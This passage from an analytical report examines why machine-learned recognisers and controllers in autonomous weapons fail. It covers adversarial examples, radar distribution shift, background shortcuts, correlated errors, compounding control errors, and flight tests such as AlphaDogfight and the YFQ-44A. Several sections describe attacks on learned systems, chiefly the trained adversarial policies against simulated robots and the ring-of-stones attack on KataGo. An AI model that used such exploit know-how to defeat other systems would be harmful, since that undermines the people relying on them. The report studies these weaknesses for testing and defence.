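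Defences have improved since then. The main one is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on deliberately altered images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four leading networks trained this way. The tests used the same 1,000 photographs for every network, and the attack could change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255.

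| Network | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Even for the best of these networks, the attack nearly doubled the error rate, from 20.3 to 37.7 per cent. Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the ten most robust networks on each of several benchmarks with ordinarily trained ones, and finds them between 4.6 and 15.1 percentage points less accurate than the median ordinary network. The protection is narrow as well. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark by Dai and colleagues that tested 16 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. In the worst case across those attacks, the networks did worse than random guessing.

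Reznik's team also tested whether hardened networks sort images the way people do. They generated 1,008 images on which two of the four networks disagreed, with one choosing "military plane", for example, and the other "garbage truck". Then they asked 60 people to choose between the same two labels. The networks matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time. The design guarantees an average of about 50 per cent, because exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matches each person's choice. The results for 17 other hardened networks, which were not used to generate the images, are more informative. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. An operator would therefore probably still find some of a hardened network's mistakes surprising.

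Most of these attacks alter the numbers in an image file, which an enemy without access to the weapon's computer cannot do directly. But physical objects can cause similar errors. Eckersley gives the example of a model turtle whose markings led a network to label it a rifle. The percentages measure how much damage a capable opponent could do under the rules of the test, and are little guide to how often a weapon would meet such an object.

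### Unfamiliar scenes, angles and sensors

Recognition can fail just as badly without an opponent. Some of the best recent evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds images from echoes collected along an aircraft's flight path and works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists the conditions a robust recogniser should withstand, including changes of pose, moving parts, partly hidden targets, noise and jamming.

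In *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several such changes one at a time. They flew a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene, then trained ten neural networks to identify the type. For each test they left one condition out of the training set. Random guessing would be correct 2.5 per cent of the time.

| Difference between training and test images | Training images | Best accuracy of the ten networks |
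|---|---|---|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Another radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Another polarisation (orientation of the radar wave) | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Steeper downward view (15° in training; 30°, 45° and 60° in the test) | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| Open ground in training; city, factory and woodland in the test | 19,584 | 33.6% |
| Another side of the vehicle | 18,636 | 29.0% |

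Accuracy fell modestly when the sensor settings changed and drastically when the scene or angle changed. The smaller training sets might explain part of the drop, but probably not much of it. In another test, which did not deliberately change the conditions, the best network reached 85.2 per cent accuracy on 50 types of vehicle after training on only 18,071 images.

The table also overstates how well any single network performed, because different networks came first in different rows. The network that scored highest on a new side of the vehicle scored lowest in new scenes, at 12.9 per cent. ConvNeXt scored 96.0 per cent on the random split but only 16.5 per cent in new scenes. A weapon would normally carry one network and have to use it in all these conditions.

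A weapon's task might be easier than these classification tests, which count confusing two types of lorry as an error. That mistake would not matter for a drone that only has to tell armoured vehicles from everything else. But the task would also be harder, because a drone's camera would also pick up barns and rocks, while every test image contained one of the 40 vehicle types. All ten classifiers were neural networks, so we can't tell from these results whether written rules would have done better.

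In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), Mousa Shaya looked more closely at the downward angle. Shaya used the same radar images but gave each network 230 training images per vehicle type, however many angles these covered. Average accuracy was 57 per cent when the test angle was 15° from the nearest training angle, 39 per cent at 30° and 26 per cent at 45°. Spreading the 230 images over more angles didn't help. At a gap of 15°, networks trained at one, two and three angles scored 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 per cent.

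In Shaya's experiments, adding steep-angle training images for some vehicle types made networks worse at recognising the others from that angle. Networks trained only on images taken at 15° identified 22.4 per cent of vehicles when tested at 60°. In the next experiment, 30 of the 40 types had training images at both angles, while the other ten still had images only at 15°. Accuracy on these ten types fell to 9.0 per cent, although their own training images had not changed. The networks assigned 89.5 per cent of the images of these ten types to one of the other 30. Shaya attributes this to the networks learning to treat a steep view itself as a sign of those 30 types.

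This matters for weapons because armies can photograph their own vehicles from every side, but may have only a few images of an enemy's. Eckersley had warned in 2018 that classifiers can recognise only what they were trained on and cannot detect when an input is unfamiliar. Shaya calls the wrong answers "confident", but the experiment counted labels and did not report confidence scores, so it is unknown whether low scores could have warned an operator.

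### Recognition from the background

Some networks score well through shortcut learning, which means relying on a cue that happens to separate the categories in the training set, such as the ground around a vehicle. The best-known radar benchmark, MSTAR, shows how easily this can happen. The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, released it in the 1990s. It contains radar images of ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks classify about 99 per cent of the images correctly.

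Shaya blanked out the middle of every MSTAR image, leaving a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, and trained new networks on what remained. They still identified the missing vehicle 73.3 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for guessing. On Liu's more varied images, networks given only the surroundings reached 63.3 per cent. Because a vehicle's position in the image could have revealed its type, Shaya also trained networks on only the position of the blank square. These reached just 5.2 per cent.

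These networks were trained only on the background. Their results show that the background contains enough information to identify the vehicle, but not that a network given the whole image would use it. Such a network could rely on the vehicle instead, since networks trained on the central part of the image alone scored 98.5 per cent on MSTAR.

Removing the background after training gives better evidence that a network actually relies on it. Shaya cites an experiment by Belloni and colleagues in which this cut a trained classifier's accuracy from 98 to 33 per cent, almost as much as hiding the vehicle did. But a vehicle surrounded by blank space is unlike the training images, which could explain some of the fall. Shaya avoided this problem by training one set of networks on whole images and another on only the central part, then testing both in new scenes.

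| Part of the image used in training and test | Accuracy in familiar scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Centre, with the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In new scenes the networks did 8 points better without the background, so the background had been causing errors. But the whole-image networks had lost 74 points, so the background cue explains only a small part of the failure. It may explain somewhat more than 8 points, because some ground remained in the central square, which was 80 pixels wide when a typical vehicle filled about 45. Trees and buildings that hide a vehicle or add their own echoes probably account for some of the rest.

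Training on more radar images before specialising hasn't solved the problem. Shaya compared SARATR-X, a general radar model first trained on about 180,000 radar images, with a network first trained on ordinary photographs. When only the background was visible, SARATR-X was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate. In new scenes, it identified 16.8 per cent of vehicles in whole images, compared with 22.8 per cent for the other network. Liu and colleagues tested the same two designs and found the opposite order, with 19.5 per cent for SARATR-X and 16.5 per cent for the other. Both designs scored poorly in both studies, and their ranking seems to depend on details of training.

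In early tests, Shaya tried two large vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, on the MSTAR radar images. CLIP and a radar version called SARCLIP, both used without adjusting their weights, performed much worse than specially trained networks.

The problem is also older than deep networks. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing, in 2004 and 2005, that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting the ground shared by training and test images. The problem seems to come from fitting any kind of recogniser to examples. A written rule that measures a vehicle's length cannot pick up the texture of the grass, though an engineer could still set its limits badly by studying the same images.

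### Networks that tie on the test set

Training data may not determine what a network learns, even when they contain no misleading cue. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out test data. These models may behave differently from one another on other kinds of data.

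They illustrate the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate of transmission and D is how long a person stays infectious. The early case counts reveal this difference but not the two values separately. Suppose infections grow by 0.1 a day. With β = 0.15 and D = 20, the rate is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1. With β = 0.6 and D = 2, it is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. Both versions fit the early data equally well, but the first predicts that about 30 per cent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second about 1.5 per cent.

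Training a neural network means setting millions of values instead of two. D'Amour's team trained 50 copies of an image classifier called ResNet-50 on the same ImageNet photographs with the same settings. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights. The team also trained 30 versions of a larger model, BiT, which had first been trained on about 300 million images. They tested all the models on photographs with severe artificial damage and on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings and positions.

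| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: average accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 small networks scored nearly the same on ordinary photographs, but their scores were more than twenty times as spread out on pixelated ones. A network's score on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on pixelated ones. The larger model was much more accurate throughout, so it was clearly more robust to pixelation, but the choice of seed still affected its results.

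The average scores matter more for safety than the spread between networks. Pixelation lowered the small networks' scores by about 56 points on average, and most of the 50 were within a few points of one another afterwards. D'Amour and colleagues are right that underspecification is a separate cause of failure, but its effect on these tests was much smaller than the drop common to all the networks.

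The team found a similar effect in medicine. It tested ten networks for detecting eye disease that differed only in how their last stage of training began. The networks performed alike on photographs from familiar cameras. On photographs from a type of camera missing from the training set, their accuracy varied more, and two of them had clearly different calibration.

A manufacturer could run into the same problem after replacing a drone's infrared camera. Unlike written software, which keeps the same limits for size and heat when rebuilt from the same code, a network retrained on the same images with a different random seed becomes a different recogniser, and the standard test may not reveal the difference. A field trial of one set of weights is therefore weak evidence about another set, even if both came from the same process.

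### Errors that recognisers share

Designers often protect against an unreliable part by adding a second one. Suppose a drone carries two recognisers, attacks only if both accept the target, and each wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the harmless objects it sees. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of cases, or one in 400. If the errors are correlated, the chance is

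p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the error rate of each recogniser and r is the correlation between their errors. With p = 0.05 and r = 0.6, this gives 0.0025 + 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.031. Both recognisers are now wrong in 3.1 per cent of cases, about one in 32. The second recogniser still removes some errors, but the wrong attacks that remain are twelve times as frequent as the designer expected. This is a common-mode failure.

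The figures from D'Amour and colleagues give a lower limit for such a correlation, although they did not calculate it. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, each ResNet-50 network was wrong 24.1 per cent of the time, and two of them gave different labels for 16.0 per cent of the images. Their labels must differ whenever exactly one network is wrong, so exactly one was wrong on at most 16.0 per cent of the images. Each network was therefore wrong alone on at most 8.0 per cent, and both were wrong on at least 24.1 − 8.0 = 16.1 per cent. The formula then gives a correlation of at least 0.56. The same calculation works for the larger model.

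| Pair of networks and test | Error rate of each | Both wrong if independent | Both wrong, at least | Correlation, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 24.1% | 5.8% | 16.1% | 0.56 |
| BiT, ImageNet | 13.8% | 1.9% | 10.6% | 0.73 |
| BiT, ObjectNet | 48.0% | 23.0% | 35.4% | 0.49 |

So the 0.6 in the example is realistic for networks that differ only in their seed. Some of the overlap in errors probably comes from ambiguous or mislabelled photographs, which almost any recogniser would get wrong. With 1,000 categories, two networks can also both be wrong but give different answers, whereas two recognisers that choose only between "vehicle" and "not vehicle" give the same answer whenever both are wrong. The figures come from everyday photographs, so the correlation between two infrared recognisers could be higher or lower.

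The BiT networks all started from the same pretrained weights, which may be why their minimum is higher on ImageNet. Weapon developers who adapt a public model would be in a similar position. Feldman and colleagues point out that a given set of data often has only one best model, and call the resulting monoculture a predictable single point of failure. They recommend building diverse models for the same task. Changing the random seed evidently doesn't provide enough diversity. Two recognisers that use different sensors, such as radar and infrared, might share fewer errors, but this would need to be measured.

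A deception designed for one network may also work on another. Nguyen and colleagues found that two separately trained networks both classified some of the team's meaningless images with at least 99.99 per cent confidence, while other images fooled only the network they were made for.

Copies of the same weapon have even less protection, because they share flaws. Scharre therefore advises militaries to consider the damage that all weapons of a type could do together.

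An average error rate conceals this danger. If 100 drones each misidentify their target 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, between one and nine drones go wrong on most days. If snow causes all the errors, and it snows one day in twenty, all 100 drones go wrong on the snowy day and none on the other nineteen. Both cases average five errors a day, so a test report that gave only the average would not distinguish them.

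### From a network's error to an interaction

All these experiments end when the network returns a label. They show that recognisers are brittle, and sometimes why, but a wrong label is the failure of one component. Perrow counts common-mode connections as a feature of complex systems, but the correlated errors are not interactions between components, because two recognisers that misread the same image do not change each other's behaviour.

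Shaya's angle experiments come closest to measuring one side of an interaction. Networks trained at 15° scored 88.0 per cent at that angle, 54.6 at 30°, 41.0 at 45° and 22.4 at 60°. Shaya set the angle by choosing the images, but on a drone it would depend on the steering, and a steep dive could take the recogniser through the whole range in seconds.

Shaya suggests a written check that compares the current angle with the nearest angle in the image library and refers the case to an analyst when the gap is large. The check would depend on the aircraft's estimate of its angle, so it would add another connection between components. To find out whether these connections cause accidents, researchers would need to run an experiment in which the network's output moves the camera.

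## Simulations and flight tests of learned control

A learned controller's commands partly determine the next image it receives, whereas a recogniser being tested on photographs gets the same next photograph whether or not it mislabels the current one. If a drone turns too far left, the target moves nearer the edge of the picture. If the training flights rarely showed targets there, the next command may be worse, and the one after that worse again.

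Hand-written guidance laws work in the same kind of loop. Under proportional navigation, a missile that turns too little still measures a rotating line of sight to the target, so the law keeps commanding more turn and the error shrinks. A learned controller may correct itself just as well in situations like those in its training, but its own mistakes can take it into unfamiliar situations where it may not.

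### How errors compound

The standard analysis concerns imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. Suppose the network picks a wrong action in a fraction ε of the situations the expert meets. If it stayed in such situations for T steps, it would make Tε mistakes on average. But one mistake can take it into situations the expert never met, where its error rate could be much higher. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a limit that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier:

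cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + T²ε

Each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. T is squared because the network can make its first mistake at any of T steps, with a probability of about ε at each, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra penalty can reach 100² × 0.001 = 10, out of a maximum total of 100.

Ross and colleagues reduce this growth with a procedure called DAgger. The network first learns from the expert's demonstrations. Then it controls the system itself, and the expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached. The developers add these answers to the training set, retrain the network and repeat. If the network's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, the limit becomes

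cost of the copy ≤ cost of the expert + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the extra cost in the example is at most 1 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

That comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The two error rates come from different situations, and 0.001 is harder to achieve in the untidy situations a learner gets into. The guarantee for the whole procedure also adds a constant that does not grow with T. Most importantly, u = 1 assumes that the expert can recover from any mistake with little added loss. If a wrong command near the ground causes a crash, u can be as large as T, and the limit is again quadratic in T.

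Both formulas give upper limits, and actual losses may be much smaller. But Ross and colleagues cite an example that comes fairly close to the quadratic limit. It involves sequence prediction, where each prediction becomes the input to the next. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes in this example is about 4.7, or 47 times Tε.

Later research has both lowered and raised the estimate. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that copying an expert doesn't always lead to quadratic growth. The gap between the copy's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to T if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the same network acts at every step, that network can represent the expert exactly, and training uses a logarithmic loss like the −ln(p) described earlier. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot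 and an Atari game, the copies did no worse relative to the expert on longer tasks.

Steering a weapon may be a harder case because fin and throttle commands are continuous. A network that imitates an expert can only approximate the expert's rudder angle, whereas it can match a chess move exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for some systems the network's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though disturbances to the system die out by themselves. In the paper's simulation of one such system, sending no commands eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

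The proof is about worst cases and covers copies whose commands vary smoothly with the situation and contain at most simple random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues also found remedies, such as recording more varied demonstrations or having the network commit to several actions at a time. The result shows that a low error rate on recorded flights can't rule out this behavior, but it doesn't show that a particular drone would behave this way.

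Reinforcement learning avoids part of the problem, because the policy trains in situations that its own actions produce, including ones where it must recover from its mistakes. But this training takes place only in the simulator, and only against the opponents used there.

### Opponents who search for weaknesses

Even a heavily trained policy can lose to an inept opponent whose behavior exploits its weaknesses. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this on simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies*. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The robots they attacked had trained for at least 680 million time steps against earlier versions of their opponents. The team froze the runner's network and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never learned to stand up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position,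 and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

To find the cause, the team tested a runner that could not see where the blocker was.

| Blocker | Blocker's wins when the runner can see it | Blocker's wins when the runner cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Trained against this runner | 86% | about 1% |

Seeing the opponent helped the runner in ordinary games but badly hurt its play in the others. The mixed difference introduced earlier is 86 − 1 − 47 + 78 = 116 percentage points, a very large interaction between the runner's sight and the opponent's behaviour. Nobody had planned this interaction or could have seen it from the runner's record against ordinary blockers. Unfamiliarity alone does not explain it, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1 per cent of games. It is quite close to Perrow's hidden interactions, although it is between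 a machine and its opponent rather than between two parts of the machine.

Retraining the runner against the new blocker cut that blocker's wins from 87 to around 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained another blocker against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. But it won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the retraining may have fixed the runner's original confusion.

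These robots were not especially good at their games. To test whether a stronger policy would have fewer such weaknesses, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The attackers could run the network on any position but could not see its weights.

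Wang's team first trained an attack that made KataGo's network, playing without search, end the game too early. The attack won 99.9 per cent of games and took 0.13 per cent as much computing to train as KataGo. The team blocked it with a written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. They then trained a second attack, which leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and works because KataGo fails to detect that the ring is about to be captured. This attack won all 1,048 games against the network without search, 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, and 72 per cent when it examined ten million.

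The attacking program loses to human amateurs, but it learned to create one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. The same method worked against other Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it themselves. Systems built by different groups therefore shared the weakness, much as image recognisers share errors.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training a new attack against each defended program, which examined 65,536 positions per move.

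| Defence | Games won by the new attack |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added known attack positions to its training | 56% |
| Tseng's team alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds | 42% |
| Tseng's team trained a program with a different network design, a vision transformer | 78% |

Programs with the first two defences usually beat the attacks they had trained against, and new attacks needed more computing than before. One of the new attacks that needed less computing won 81 per cent of games against the program from the nine rounds when that program examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, and suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. But most of the successful new attacks were variations on the ring of stones,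 which a human beginner can learn to avoid from a short explanation.

These findings matter in war because an enemy has a strong reason to look for such positions. If a drone's controller fails in one situation in a million, test pilots may never come across that situation, and the flaw would hardly matter in peacetime. But an enemy who discovers the situation can create it on every flight, so the average error rate no longer describes the risk.

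Whether an enemy could find such a weakness depends largely on access. Someone who captures a working drone may be able to run its network on chosen inputs, roughly the access Wang's team had. Because copies share the same frozen weights, a weakness found in one drone would remain in the others until an update. An enemy without a copy of the software would get far fewer attempts than attackers in a simulator, who can play millions of games at no risk. Aircraft also can't take up any position they like.

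These three studies show that a learned policy can be extremely good on average and still have a weakness that its developers had not found and that an opponent can exploit easily and repeatedly. They don't show that learned controllers are easier to beat than rule-based ones, because none of them attacked a rule-based controller for comparison. Rule-based controllers also have weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. Pilots were releasing flares to draw off heat-seeking missiles long before anyone trained a neural network to steer one.

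### AlphaDogfight

Research on learned control of aircraft has mostly tested whether the policies can perform their tasks. For its AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA invited eight companies to build programs for simulated close-range combat between two F-16s. In 2020 the winning program beat an expert human pilot, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024).

The best technical account is *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), by the team that finished second, then at Lockheed Martin. The team's agent had two levels of neural networks. At the lower level, three networks each specialised in certain situations and sent aileron, elevator, rudder and throttle commands 50 times a second. A fourth network chose which of the three flew the aircraft. The rest was conventional code, including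 the simulated aircraft's flight control system, which received these commands, and the reward formulas, which engineers wrote using their knowledge of air combat.

Several networks passing control to one another could interact in unexpected ways. Pope's team reduced that risk by freezing the three specialists before training the network that chose between them, so it trained with the same versions it would later use. If developers then replaced a specialist, the network would be choosing among specialists that included one it had not trained with.

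The agent beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0. This is good evidence that it could fight well under the rules of the contest, but five bouts are too few to estimate its reliability well. An agent with a 55 per cent chance of winning each bout would win five in a row about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

The rules also removed much of what makes real combat difficult. The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and orientation, with no sensor noise. Neither aircraft fired anything. An agent did damage by keeping its opponent within a narrow cone ahead of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. The damage per second was

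(3,000 − distance in feet) / 2,500

which is 0.8 at 1,000 feet and 0.2 at 2,500. An aircraft that dropped below 1,000 feet lost the bout. This served as the ground, but it was a rule of the game, and an agent could break it during training as often as it took to learn.

A bout could last 300 seconds, or 15,000 commands. The quadratic limit for imitation is useless over that many steps, because with ε = 0.001 it allows an extra cost of 225,000 when the worst possible total is 15,000. This agent learned by reinforcement, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly. But a guarantee for five minutes of flight would require something other than an error rate per command.

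### The X-62A and Gripen E

DARPA then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, or VISTA, a modified F-16 developed by Lockheed Martin that can carry experimental flight software. According to the 2024 survey, developers in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme loaded an agent onto the aircraft and showed that the agent could control it on several flights. The adversaries and weapons were simulated.

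*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper by an experimental test pilot, describes how developers tested each agent before it flew, first in software alone and then with the aircraft's hardware connected to a simulation. The procedure also fixed in advance what the agent could observe, which commands it could give, what task it had and how the teams trained it. These restrictions sensibly protect an expensive aircraft and the people in it, but they keep the agent close to its training conditions. The paper adds that the X-62A tests did not include real sensors, jamming or similar interference, or adversaries that refuse to cooperate. The flights therefore test one kind of distribution shift, from simulated to real aerodynamics, and leave out most of the conditions that caused failures in the recognition experiments and in Go.

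The most detailed published safety results from the aircraft concern conventional software. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of a written safety layer that keeps the aircraft within set limits, whether a person or a program is flying it. Between 9 and 20 September 2024 the layer completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. Even if these count as 14 independent trials, the failure rate could be as high as about 19 per cent, because a system that failed that often would still pass all 14 about one time in twenty. A human pilot gave the commands, and although deliberate attempts to break the limits are a demanding test, a learned policy might push against them in ways that no pilot would think of.

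Saab and the German defence company Helsing took a similar step in 2025, when they flew an AI agent on a Gripen E fighter with a pilot in the cockpit. A pilot provides slack if there is time to notice a problem and take over, so a safe record with a pilot on board does not show that the same software would be safe in an uncrewed weapon.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme is developing uncrewed jets to fly alongside crewed fighters. One of them is the YFQ-44A, built by the American company Anduril. *Autonomy software flight test completed on YFQ-44A aircraft by Shield AI* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Shield AI, another American company, completed the first test of its Hivemind autonomy software on the aircraft. The test included mission updates during the flight and some basic behaviours. Shephard Media's *Anduril marks new milestones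 with YFQ-44A flight tests* describes a further demonstration, in which the aircraft switched in mid-air between Hivemind and Anduril's own software, Lattice, and both systems completed their tests.

In July the Air Force practised refuelling, arming and relaunching the aircraft with inert missiles while test officials collected data, according to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026). In October an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A in flight, and the aircraft's software worked out the manoeuvres, including simulated combat tasks, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*.

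Later that month, on 26 October, several of the programme's aircraft for the first time flew in formation under Hivemind and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range, according to Stassis (2026) in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*. Shield AI did not disclose how many aircraft took part or which models (UA.News, *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*). The company hopes the Air Force will eventually be able to fly a mission, update the software overnight and fly again the next day.

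These tests show that the software can run on the aircraft, take orders and coordinate several jets. They are weak evidence about learned control, because the published descriptions of Hivemind list what it does without separating trained networks from hand-written code. A conventional route-planning program can also re-route around an obstacle, for example. The reports also omit the number of attempts, how often a person stepped in, and what went wrong. Switching between two autonomy programs in flight could cause an unplanned interaction, and one successful switch can't show how often that would happen.

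The Air Force wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032, in a total fleet of 1,000. Before relying on them, it could look for failures the way Wang's team did with KataGo, whose excellent record against strong players had not revealed its weakness to the ring of stones. Testers would freeze the flight software, train an opponent to beat it in a simulator, and then try the winning manoeuvres against the real aircraft with simulated weapons. Some weaknesses would turn out to be flaws in the simulator. To find out how much training adds to the weaknesses, testers would have to spend the same time and computing power attacking a controller written by hand.

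## Studies of machine-learning pipelines: entanglement and hidden feedback loops

Web companies connect models in chains much like the chain from a weapon's sensor to its steering, and their engineers have described what happens when someone changes one model. Their reports and a few experiments are the most direct evidence on how components interact.

### Google's account of technical debt

The best-known report is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. Technical debt is the extra work that building software quickly creates later, such as having to change code that nobody documented. Sculley's team argues that learned systems have the usual technical debt and some of their own. Developers who cannot write down the behaviour they want from a model also have trouble writing down which of its properties other components can depend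 on.

**Entanglement.** The team sums this up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Training sets all of a model's weights together, so if one input changes and developers retrain the model, the weights on every other input may change too. Suppose a drone estimates distance by combining a laser rangefinder with a pair of cameras, and a training program looks for the weights with the smallest average squared error. If the two sensors' errors are independent and average zero, the best weight for the laser is

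camera error variance / (laser error variance + camera error variance)

With equal variances, each sensor gets a weight of 0.5. Suppose the manufacturer fits a better laser with a quarter of the variance. After retraining, the laser's weight is 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.8 and the cameras' weight is 0.2, although the cameras haven't changed. The estimate is better on average, but if the laser beam hits a hedge and the reading is 1,000 metres short, the combined distance is 800 metres short instead of 500. An engineer could choose the same weights by hand, but would know that the drone relied less on its cameras.

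Some entanglement is only interaction between features inside one model. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (2026) treats the Google principle mainly as a problem of this kind, found in networks trained end to end. Entanglement becomes interaction between components when the inputs come from separate parts of the weapon, as they do here.

Models that check one another can also become entangled. In the earlier example, two recognisers each accepted 5 per cent of harmless objects, and because their errors were independent, both accepted the same object only once in 400. Suppose developers replace one of them with a better network that accepts only 3 per cent. If the other recogniser also accepts two-thirds of those objects, both are now wrong in 2 per cent of cases, eight times as often as before.

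Developers who have a model for one task and need one for a slightly different task may train a small second model to correct the first one's output. For example, they might add a winter correction to a recogniser trained on summer images. The correction is fitted to the first model's particular errors, so improving the first model can make the correction wrong. Stacking several corrections creates a correction cascade, which can lead to what Sculley's team calls an improvement deadlock, where improving any one model makes the whole system worse.

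A model may have "undeclared consumers", other teams that use its output without telling its owners, often by reading it from a log. A program that schedules drone flights might read the recogniser's scores this way. The recogniser's developers could then disrupt the schedule with an update, without knowing the two were connected.

**Unstable data dependencies.** A model may depend on a signal that somebody else updates, and even a correction to that signal can do harm. If a thermal camera has always read two degrees too high, a network trained on its readings has adapted to the error, and an unannounced recalibration gives the network inputs that differ from its training data. Developers can keep a frozen copy of the old signal, but the copy goes out of date.

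Sculley's team calls a feedback loop direct when a model influences which data it is trained on, and hidden when two systems influence each other through the outside world. In one of the team's examples, one program chooses the products on a web page and another chooses the reviews. Changing either program alters what visitors click on, and therefore the other program's data. Trading models at two investment companies could affect each other in the same way.

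The paper reports experience and contains no experiment, no count of how often each problem occurred, and no comparison with systems built from written rules. The most striking accident it describes is the trading firm Knight Capital's loss of $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently caused by obsolete experimental code. The team compares such leftover code to a known problem in traditional software, so the case is poor evidence of a danger specific to machine learning.

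Later work has added more accounts of practical experience but few measurements. In *Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning*, Arpteg, Brinne and colleagues (2018) identified twelve challenges in seven industrial projects, including property valuation and the detection of poker-playing programs. One challenge was the difficulty of isolating a single function inside a trained network. They gathered this evidence largely by taking part in the projects.

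*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies and sorts the problems they describe into 31 types. Hidden feedback loops appear in nine of the studies, undeclared consumers in six and correction cascades in four. These numbers count publications that discuss a problem, not systems that have it, and each count includes the Google paper. The review defines a correction cascade more loosely, as any fix that causes a new defect elsewhere. The most frequent types were poor data (27 studies), improvised code for connecting components (18) and inadequate testing (17), all of which can also affect conventional software. The same group's *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt* (2026) uses conceptual argument to extend the list to systems of cooperating AI agents.

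### Experiments on connected models

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) measured how improving one part of a system affects the whole, using the image-captioning system mentioned earlier. Its detector lists words for what it finds in a picture, its language model writes 500 likely captions without access to the picture, and its ranking program picks the best one. Building better versions of each part would have taken too long, so the team paid online workers to correct the parts' outputs, fed the corrections back into the system, and had other workers judge the final captions for 1,000 images.

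| Outputs that workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector, activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector, objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
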